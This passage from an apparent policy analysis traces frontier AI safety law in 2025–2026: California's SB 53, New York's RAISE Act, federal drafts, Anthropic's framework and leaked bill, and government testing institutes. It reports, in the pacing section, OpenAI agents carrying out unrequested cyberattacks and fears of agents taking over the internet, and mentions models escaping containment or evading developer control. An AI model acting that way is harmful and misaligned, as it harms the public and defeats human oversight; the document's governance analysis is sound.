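New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or to replace its entire text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a version that took much of its wording from California's law and kept several of New York's provisions. The table shows how the requirements changed.

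| Step | What the developer must do | Who is covered | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (September 2023) | Match safeguards to capability levels, and pause if they fall behind | Anthropic | None |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Publish a framework with risk thresholds; don't develop or deploy a model that can't be kept below them | Sixteen companies at first | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Write a safety protocol; hire an auditor; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% |
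| RAISE Act as first passed (June 2025) | Write a safety protocol; report incidents within 72 hours; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training compute | Up to $10 million, then $30 million |
| EU code (July 2025) | Set risk levels and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable; report to the EU's AI Office | Signatories with the most capable models, normally those above 10²⁵ operations | None under the code; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, if higher, under the AI Act |
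| SB 53 (September 2025) | Publish a framework and follow it; report incidents within 15 days | Models above 10²⁶ operations, from developers with over $500 million in revenue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) | Publish a framework much like California's; report incidents within 72 hours | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

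Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, follows the same model and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

The penalties differ more than the duties do. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue that spent $1 billion on the computing power to train a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million if the model caused serious harm or an imminent danger. The EU can fine the same developer up to $600 million for breaking the AI Act. California can fine it up to $1 million (0.005% of its revenue) for each violation of SB 53.

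### What lawmakers kept, added and dropped

SB 53 follows METR's five parts closely, except the one about stopping. On limits, a large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". It must also describe how it tests for those capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it secures its unreleased models against theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which addresses METR's concern about hidden changes.

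METR wanted developers to be prepared to pause. SB 53 requires developers only to describe how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Assembly committee analysts wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A developer could set very high thresholds, publish them and still comply. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but neither ban became law.

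California's lawmakers also added requirements that a company could not have created for itself. Most importantly, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They must also send the state regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and they may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

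The Assembly committee lists other changes that legislators made in the last weeks before the vote "to address opposition concerns". They removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers, limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and barred cities and counties from making their own frontier AI rules.

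New York also changed its RAISE Act after pressure from the technology industry, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final law still differs from California's because it keeps the 72-hour deadline and gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That office may be able to make the duties more demanding without another vote of the legislature.

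### Did lawmakers follow the companies?

Anthropic believes its policy helped to bring about SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code, and says the principles behind its own and similar policies helped to inform them. The laws do resemble the policies, but lawmakers and companies could both have taken the idea from the same researchers, and the dates give this explanation some support.

In September 2023, within days of Anthropic's first policy, METR could already cite a California state senator's press release and a speech by a British minister, Michelle Donelan, that discussed responsible scaling. These politicians had not waited to see whether the idea worked. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI were the only leading developers with such policies. Non-profits concerned with AI safety sponsored that bill, and SB 53 had three non-profit sponsors, including Encode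 Justice, so the idea could reach the legislature without going through a developer.

Some of the same experts also worked on both the California report and the EU code. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, reviewed a draft of the report, and Anka Reuel of Stanford helped to write it. All three also chaired or vice-chaired groups that drafted the code. One network of people, much like the epistemic communities that Haas described, may have done much to shape rules in Sacramento and Brussels that look like separate endorsements of an idea.

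That network overlaps with the companies. None of the California report's writers or reviewers listed a frontier developer as their affiliation, but one reviewer, Miles Brundage, had recently led policy research at OpenAI, and another, Helen Toner, had sat on its board. In 2023 Anderljung led a widely read paper on regulating frontier AI, with co-authors who included OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies and is married to Anthropic's president, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy. It may be impossible to say whether an idea that circulated among these people came from the companies or the researchers.

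By the drafters' own account, the companies played a modest part. Bommasani and colleagues note that many developers had published frameworks with thresholds that trigger safety measures, and they recommend incentives for developers to create such practices and follow through on them. But they doubt that promises alone will be enough, and write that only time will show whether real accountability follows. Their main lessons came from elsewhere. Tobacco and oil companies had known their products did harm and had misled the public, which was a reason to require disclosure and outside checks. On a Stanford transparency index that Bommasani had helped create, the major AI developers averaged only 31% for openness about how they reduced risks. The Assembly committee lists SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the working group's report as the inspirations for SB 53, but no company's policy.

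Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 can't explain the law's contents, because it came in September 2025, about two months after Wiener had added the working group's ideas and a few days after the last major amendments. The endorsement may still have helped the bill pass, since a governor worried about driving away AI companies could point to one that wanted the law. Anthropic could have shaped the text in private earlier, though no public account shows this.

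The companies probably had the most influence by showing that the idea was practical. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that policymakers care enormously about which safety practices are feasible without slowing the industry, so it is much easier to require what developers already do. Anthropic made this argument in its letter to the legislature, writing that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. Karnofsky is not a neutral source, but his account fits which requirements became law. Developers were already publishing frameworks and reports on their models, and California made both compulsory. No developer regularly submitted to independent audits of its compliance or gave a regulator the power to block a release, and neither California nor New York enacted either requirement.

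If this is right, the companies' practice has so far also limited what lawmakers demand. But the industry lobbied against the stricter provisions too, so we can't tell whether legislators dropped the audits because nobody had tried them or because business groups objected. Rather than limiting regulation, Karnofsky had hoped in 2023, voluntary policies would set a minimum for it if politicians became seriously worried about AI. He thought the policies might be the best available result if politicians did not.

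The clearest evidence of industry influence is therefore in what lawmakers removed from the bill, and it doesn't suggest that they were rewarding good conduct. The business groups that opposed SB 53 or demanded changes, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet, had no particular record of making AI safe. They still won a lower penalty and the removal of audits, even though the working group's emphasis on outside evaluation had favoured keeping them. They also argued in their letter that the law should depend on how dangerous a model is rather than on the size of its developer, and they could quote the working group in support, but legislators kept a revenue test and raised the threshold.

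California influenced the final text of New York's law more than any developer did. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states. Hochul presented her law as building on it to create a "unified benchmark". Once one large state had a statute, companies facing a stricter bill elsewhere could ask for the same rules, regardless of their own records.

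### How the companies' policies have changed since

Developers loosened some of their original promises while the laws were taking shape. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the commitment at the centre of its first policy. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding safeguards are in the second group. It replaced the old commitments with a roadmap of goals, which it calls public but nonbinding, and reports every three to six months on the risks of its models. It requires outside review of these reports in some circumstances.

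Anthropic gave three reasons for changing its policy. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the US federal government had shown little interest in safety rules, and the safeguards planned for the most capable models might be impossible for a company to achieve alone. Karnofsky, who led the change, adds that under the old policy, declaring that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think this led the company to make unreasonable decisions. He also doubts that any frontier developer would pause for long on its own because of such a policy.

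Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. GovAI's analysts, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it wouldn't honour. But they worry that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

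SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic made this change, but the law did not prevent it. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic had warned that without a law, developers might face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programmes to compete. But the law requires a developer to have a framework and does not specify what commitments it must contain, and the developer can revise the framework if it explains why. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through public documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can change its scaling policy without breaking the law.

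The law may even encourage vaguer promises. A developer can be fined for ignoring its own framework if it commits to pausing at a certain threshold and then doesn't, but a commitment only to consider a pause leaves it almost nothing to violate. The fine is too small to matter much to a company of Anthropic's size, but being candid carries other risks. In the filing for its stock market listing, which Lansing quotes, Anthropic warned investors that regulators could use its disclosures to impose stricter requirements on it than on "less transparent competitors".

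## What did the leading developers ask for in 2026?

By March 2026 California and New York had similar laws on frontier AI, and the main contest shifted to federal law. A federal law could extend the state rules to the whole country, replace them with weaker ones, or go further than any state had. Anthropic publicly asked for more than any other developer, and its requests changed between June and December.

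### The framework and the FRONTIER Act

The first proposal came from Congress in early June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would apply to large frontier developers and give their outside inspectors full access to company records, staff and systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, developers that failed to comply could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, while SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. The draft would also establish CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, in law and give it $300 million over three years.

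ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* explains that the inspectors would have judged whether a developer's safety framework was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. SB 53 gives nobody this power.

In exchange, the states would lose some of their power over frontier AI. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft spared general state laws, common-law claims, and laws that apply once an AI system is in use. The audit and disclosure duties and the freeze on the broadest state powers would expire together after three years unless Congress renewed them.

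On 11 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The same month, Anthropic (2026) proposed its Advanced AI Framework, which would bind developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic clearly meets both the computing and the financial conditions, so it was asking for rules that would apply to itself.

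These developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the least demanding evaluator. To prevent it, a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Anthropic also suggested exploring licences for evaluators and paying them from public money or a common fund.

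The framework was less definite about who could stop a dangerous model. Anthropic wanted some way to "block or deter" a release but gave lawmakers several options. An agency might impose fines or prohibitions itself, or it might have to sue. In an emergency it might act at once, with the order lapsing unless a court upheld it. Anthropic was firmer about state laws, saying Congress should override them only if it enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the framework, and even then only for specific functions such as testing and reporting. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* called this a direct shot at the White House's campaign against state AI laws.

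A congressional draft included outside audits before Anthropic published its framework, so the public record doesn't support crediting the company with their inclusion. Anthropic may have argued for them in private.

Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The government relied on existing export control law and cited no statute about AI safety. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Anthropic then withdrew the models from all users because it feared breaking the order by accident. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted. It had asked for safeguards against government overreach before the June order, which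 gave it a recent and expensive example.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version of their proposal as the FRONTIER Act. In the Senate, Republican majority leader John Thune was close to agreeing a bill with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to sources who spoke to the news outlet Punchbowl, whose story is relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to …*. Anthropic reportedly wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

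If the report is right, one company delayed an agreement between senior senators of both parties, which is more influence than the public record of SB 53 shows. But the report relies on second-hand accounts from anonymous sources, and senators may find it convenient to blame a company for a deal that was failing anyway. Of Anthropic's two demands, disclosure would have put a burden on every developer, including Anthropic, while a weaker injunction power would have relieved them all.

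### September: pacing and the White House accord

In mid-September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. No leading developer had made this a central demand before. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

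Each step of his plan would bind different parties:

1. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. This would bind all of them, and it needs government help, because competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law (chatbot subscribers sued four companies over the idea that same month).
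3. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, so far as each side could check the other's compliance.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agreed that competition was producing the worst possible outcomes but asked who should set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters, and was about to go public, so it might have found a slowdown convenient. Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, also complained about who was defining the rules. OpenAI called that month for US-led standards, which would leave companies elsewhere following rules made in Washington.

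On 29 September the White House issued its Accord on Super Intelligence, which set out four steps for the companies that signed. It contained no penalties, so a signatory that ignored the steps would risk mainly its reputation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. On that account, the White House was advising Anthropic's rivals to do something similar to what Anthropic had begun alone in mid-September. This looks like a quick success for leading by example, although the accord let each company decide how much an evaluator would see, and Amodei has an obvious interest in describing it as an endorsement of his plan.

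### What the leaked draft would have done

On 16 October, Politico published a 37-page draft bill and reported that Anthropic's representatives had been showing it to lawmakers. Every page is marked as last edited on 29 September. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, found that the text never mentions Anthropic, but a company spokesperson confirmed where it came from. The spokesperson's statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), described the bill as representing the June framework.

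The draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and included a $500 million revenue test. Its compute threshold was a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so the draft was broader on this point. The largest developers would publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days, and have outside evaluators assess their models every 180 days. Hashim, whose article attacks the draft, still thought it improved on FRONTIER in its rules for company security, for models that escape containment, and for automated AI research.

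Its rules for blocking a model were much narrower. The government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 30 people and cost $900 million would fall below both thresholds. The requirement that a risk be imminent could exclude more cases than the thresholds do. If a developer's tests suggested a 5% chance that a model would escape control within two years, a judge might well decide that the risk was not imminent, although the possible harm would be far above the threshold.

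To have a model suspended, the Commerce Department would have to petition a single federal court in Washington, which could order an initial suspension of 45 days. Commerce would need to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator. The court would also have to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

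Evaluators would register with Commerce but could certify themselves. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. That condition would give little protection, because the developer could hire a more lenient firm for the next assessment six months later. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Credit-rating agencies worked under a similar arrangement before 2008.

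Anthropic's draft would also override state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, but leave alone state laws on subjects like children and privacy. Hashim thought FRONTIER handled this in much the same way, except that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Stanciuc reports that no other agency or official could suspend one either.

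The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With the state laws gone, only a new act of Congress could make the rules stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said anyone overriding state safety laws should at least create a federal regime that can evolve.

Anthropic's spokesperson described the draft as the framework in legislative form, so we can compare the two.

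| Subject | Framework (June) | Draft bill (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Publish standards for them, explore licences, perhaps rate them and assign them at random | They register and certify themselves, and the developer may pay them |
| Stopping a model | An agency acts itself or goes to court, possibly with temporary orders in an emergency | Only Commerce can ask, and only one court can order it |
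| Updating the rules | Yearly review of who is covered, and possibly rulemaking by the agency | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| State laws | Override them only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the framework | Override them on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

On the second row, the draft is consistent with the framework, which listed court enforcement as one option and said lawmakers could start with a lighter approach. The other rows are harder to defend as a translation of the framework. The draft drops the framework's protections against evaluator shopping. It also does not meet the condition Anthropic had attached to overriding state law, since a regime with self-certified evaluators is weaker than the one Anthropic had proposed. Where the framework offered a range of options, the draft generally took the one that left the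 government with the least power.

### The objections and Anthropic's reply

Critics disagreed more about why Anthropic wrote the draft than about its content. Hashim thought it was clearly the work of a company that had been "targeted by a capricious executive branch" and wanted to protect itself. He also thought a bill circulated in the autumn should have been stronger than Obernolte and Trahan's, which they wrote before a summer of incidents with rogue AI systems made safety a political issue. Calvin argued that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model. If so, enacting it would leave the public worse off on this point than having no federal law, which is close to what Carpenter and Moss mean by strong capture. But Congress hadn't enacted the draft, and it wouldn't count as capture unless it became law.

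Anthropic's Anthony Cimino replied within days, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. Cimino concedes more than companies usually do. He wrote that Anthropic would revise the section on state laws to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut its models down. He accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds. He compared the draft's approach to blocking with the way courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces, and said the standard could not be so high that the government never used the power. He also said that some members of Congress won't vote for an AI law unless it limits regulation by the states or by the federal government.

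Mowshowitz found the workplace comparison unconvincing because an unsafe factory causes limited harm, whereas a mistake with a frontier model could be impossible to undo. He noted that even under workplace law, the government can get a temporary order without notifying the employer first. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down immediately and argue about it in court afterwards. He accepted that officials might abuse this power, or the threat of it, and thought the June order against Fable 5 had done lasting damage. He thought a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge would have been better than what happened.

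Cimino replied that the draft did not replace the government's export controls or its other national security powers. Commerce had used those powers in June. If he was right, the bill would have done little to prevent another order like the one that hurt Anthropic most. But Stanciuc reported that the draft barred every other agency and official from suspending a model. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and a court would probably have had to decide which was correct.

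### Amodei's account

On 7 December Amodei gave his own account in a long post on X, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published in translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He wrote that some congressional offices had asked Anthropic to put its framework into legal language, and that he told the team to do so to show that the company was serious. He saw the result as one of many parts that various members of Congress would assemble, not as a full proposal or even a starting point for a complete safety law.

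He took responsibility for two mistakes. The team had packaged the text so that it looked complete, and the language on state laws was too broad. He had not read the text himself. He wrote that if this had been a serious attempt to pass a bill, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks with lawmakers in Washington, just as he had spent weeks working on California's SB 1047.

This differs in tone from the company's October statement, in which its spokesperson called the contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) also quotes those words. The executive has reason to play down a draft that embarrassed his company, but the document gives him some support. Rijo found an empty section for findings, three possible titles, and blanks or brackets where the penalties should be.

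How important Anthropic considered the draft may not matter much. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded boss approves a trusted subordinate's proposal without checking it closely. Congressional offices without time to write an AI bill are in a similar position, and they might have copied clauses that Anthropic's own chief executive had never read. The request also partly answers the question of who sought this influence, since both Amodei and Cimino say that officials asked for the text. Neither says whether the officials valued Anthropic's safety record, its technical knowledge, or simply its willingness to draft it.

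Amodei also defended requiring the government to go to court. He argued that an agency that can block any model never has to develop a disciplined procedure, so it may approve models loosely, while one that must explain its decisions to a judge will become more rigorous. A rule that sounds lenient can therefore be strict in practice, and he believes Anthropic can see such effects because it has trained and released many models.

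The argument is reasonable, but the FDA doesn't fit it well. It can keep a new drug off the market without first asking a judge, and its critics mostly complain that it is too cautious. Amodei could answer that the FDA follows detailed procedures and that companies can sue it, which is much of what he wants. His argument supports making an agency justify its decisions, but it doesn't explain why the court should give no weight to the evaluators' findings or consider only the harm of blocking a model. Experience training models also doesn't obviously teach someone how government agencies behave.

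Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 too late to affect its text, but Amodei writes in his post that the company had earlier written a stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to the bill. He says the bill's author then had to weaken it so that at least one other large developer would stay neutral. If this is accurate, Anthropic contributed to the law before endorsing it, though other companies' opposition determined how strict it could be. Amodei also claims an important role in Illinois's law, and says that SB 53 made it possible to promote stronger bills in five other states, including Massachusetts.

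### What Anthropic asked for afterwards

By the end of November, the company had changed its position on state laws, or at least its emphasis. Amodei's second pacing essay, published on 30 November, proposed that federal law require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling". States could go further in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

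Amodei says Anthropic has asked for the same things in private as in public. The June framework and the November essay are fairly consistent with each other, and he had opposed a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025. The September draft is the exception, which he blames on haste. The evidence doesn't rule out that the company would have accepted the weaker bill if nobody had leaked it, but a company that secretly wanted to override state laws would have been unwise to start by publishing a framework that opposed doing so.

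Anthropic also adopted a small version of the speed limit itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve future ones. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will also delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that AI could reach a critical level after six more generations of Anthropic's models. Over six generations, 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, compared with 12 to 18 months for waits of 60 to 90 days.

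One would expect the gap between the two numbers from a company that wants to share the burden of safety. It accepts a small delay alone and asks for a larger one that its rivals must accept too. The design of the delay also bears on Karpf's suspicion, because a limit on everyone's progress would tend to keep the leader in front, while a delay only for models that advance the frontier falls on whoever is ahead and gives the others time to catch up. Anthropic described its own commitment as a delay of the second kind. If it later supported a law that limited everyone's progress, Karpf would have a stronger case.

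### How the other developers differed

The five large developers disagreed mainly about who should do the checking. Anthropic wanted independent evaluators, OpenAI wanted CAISI, and Google preferred to let developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body. OpenAI's plan would put most of the expertise inside government, while Google's would leave most of it with the companies.

The developers also differed over the role of state laws. OpenAI's "reverse federalism" gave state laws the lead and included independent audits, so by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were closer in their positions than their reputations suggest. Microsoft's 2023 licensing proposal was stricter than anything in Anthropic's draft. Meta was the most reluctant to accept outside rules. In 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice, which the other four developers signed.

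These positions suggest that the developer with the best reputation for safety does not always ask for the strictest rules. Anthropic's framework was demanding, but its draft bill was milder than Microsoft's earlier licensing proposal and had weaker controls on evaluators than a bill written by two members of Congress. Another complaint was about the effect on smaller companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that some social media users suspected that Anthropic's strategy would disadvantage open-source competitors. It also cites a warning by David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, that safeguards could burden smaller firms more heavily. The revenue test would exempt most start-ups, but a developer just above the threshold would still face this burden.

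### Money in elections

Developers and their investors also spent money to influence elections. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that opposes strict state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In his December post, Amodei lists funding opposition to Leading the Future as one of the ways Anthropic defended state laws.

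Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan with Public First Action's support. A campaign like this can influence lawmakers elsewhere, since anyone thinking of sponsoring a safety bill has to consider whether the same money will be spent against them. This kind of influence doesn't depend on a good record. Public First Action's money doesn't seem to have bought Bores's agreement, because he was among the critics of Anthropic's draft in October.

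Anthropic's gift was at most a fifth of what its opponents started with. If money alone decided the rules, we would expect a weak federal law that stripped the states of their powers. By early December Congress had not passed such a law, despite several attempts. Opposition from state officials of both parties may help explain why. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

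### Which motives fit

Of the motives set out earlier, the wish to write an expected rule before others do fits the draft bill best. The bill was mild, would have overridden stricter state laws, and circulated when stricter ones were on their way. The timing of the June framework fits less well, because Anthropic asked for mandatory audits before the summer's incidents had raised the threat of tough regulation, although Obernolte and Trahan's draft was already circulating. The better test will be whether the company keeps asking for strict rules once the threat has faded.

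The evidence that Anthropic wanted to raise its rivals' costs is weak. The draft's cheap audits by self-certified firms would have burdened other developers much less than inspections by licensed inspectors with full access. The framework had also proposed public or pooled money for evaluators, which would help rivals if it lowered what they paid for an audit. A wish to share the cost of safety fits the framework and the pacing essays, because their duties depend on a model's danger and bind Anthropic. It fits the draft badly, since a company with this motive should accept strong outside checks on itself.

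The draft is also hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic simply wanted control over the industry. A company that expected to steer a regulator would want it to be powerful. Anthropic proposed one that could set no standards, couldn't block a model without a judge, and would be just as weak against OpenAI or Google as against Anthropic. This looks more like the desire for autonomy that Wilson saw in the heads of government agencies. Anthropic had just spent a summer in conflict with the federal government, and Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that it feared having rules enforced against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

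But any autonomy given to one developer would have applied to all of them, and the public would have borne the risk if another company released a dangerous model. Companies that had lobbied for years against strict rules would have benefited from the same clauses without asking for them.

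## How much say have AI safety bodies gained?

Many of the laws that developers and legislators proposed in 2026 would give work to organisations that don't build AI models. Anthropic's draft bill relied on outside evaluators, OpenAI wanted a government institute to do the testing, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. The organisations best placed to do this work already test models, but only by agreement with the developers. The British and American institutes can't order a developer to hold back a model, and neither can private evaluators.

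| | What it decides | Whom it advises | What it sees only if a developer agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Which tests and research to pursue | Ministers and developers | Unreleased models |
| CAISI (United States) | Which tests to run, and the wording of voluntary guidelines | Federal agencies and developers | Unreleased models |
| METR and Apollo Research | What to conclude, and most of what to publish | Developers, lawmakers and the public | Unreleased models, internal data and staff |
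| Campaign groups and funders | Which bills and projects to support | Lawmakers | Almost everything inside the companies |

### Government institutes

In 2023 the British government set up a taskforce to study the most capable AI models, gave it an initial £100 million, and turned it into a permanent institute that November. The government said the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. Leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release, but the agreement was voluntary, and the following spring the institute was still struggling to get early access from several of them.

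Its access had improved by late 2024, when it joined its American counterpart in testing new versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. It also published Inspect, free software for testing AI models, which other evaluators adopted. In Carpenter's terms, this gives the institute a little conceptual power, because people tend to choose the tests that are easy to run with the available tools.

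The American institute began in late 2023 inside the Commerce Department's standards agency, after President Biden issued an executive order on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models. That October more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits, including both developers, asked Congress to give it a permanent legal basis. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, but his administration kept the institute, renamed it CAISI, made it the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI, and asked it to assess Chinese models. Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill of June 2026 would have established it in law.

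CAISI survived under a president who rejected most of his predecessor's AI policy, which is some evidence that useful testing work can earn a formal role. But developers also had reason to keep it, because it gave them a federal contact that might one day replace fifty state ones, and so did an administration worried about China, because it gained an assessor. CAISI has no power to stop a release. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic rested on export controls, not on CAISI's testing agreements.

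Britain has debated whether to give its AI safety institute more power. The Labour party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. Ministers said they would make the companies' testing promises legally binding and establish the institute in law, but they repeatedly delayed the bill. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, argued in 2024 that the safety institute should become part of a regulatory system with the power to demand access to models and keep unsafe ones off the market. When an institute tests only by invitation, a developer with something to hide can decline.

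The main argument against this is that companies show more to a body that cannot punish them. An engineer might talk freely to a visiting researcher about a safeguard that failed, but would probably call a lawyer before talking to a regulator. An institute that licensed models would also have to investigate failures in models it had approved. Congress separated accident investigation from rule-writing in aviation to avoid this conflict. Another objection is that the institute could not test everything itself. Marc Warner, whose company Faculty had worked for the institute, made this point in early 2024 and said it should set standards for others to test against. He was right about the institute's limits, though a firm like his might well sell such tests.

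The comparison with aviation also supports the other side. The US transport safety board has a legal right to examine wreckage and demand records without an airline's permission. Parliament could give the institute a similar right of access and leave the power to block a model to another body. Developers could then no longer refuse access, though engineers might still become more guarded.

### METR and Apollo Research

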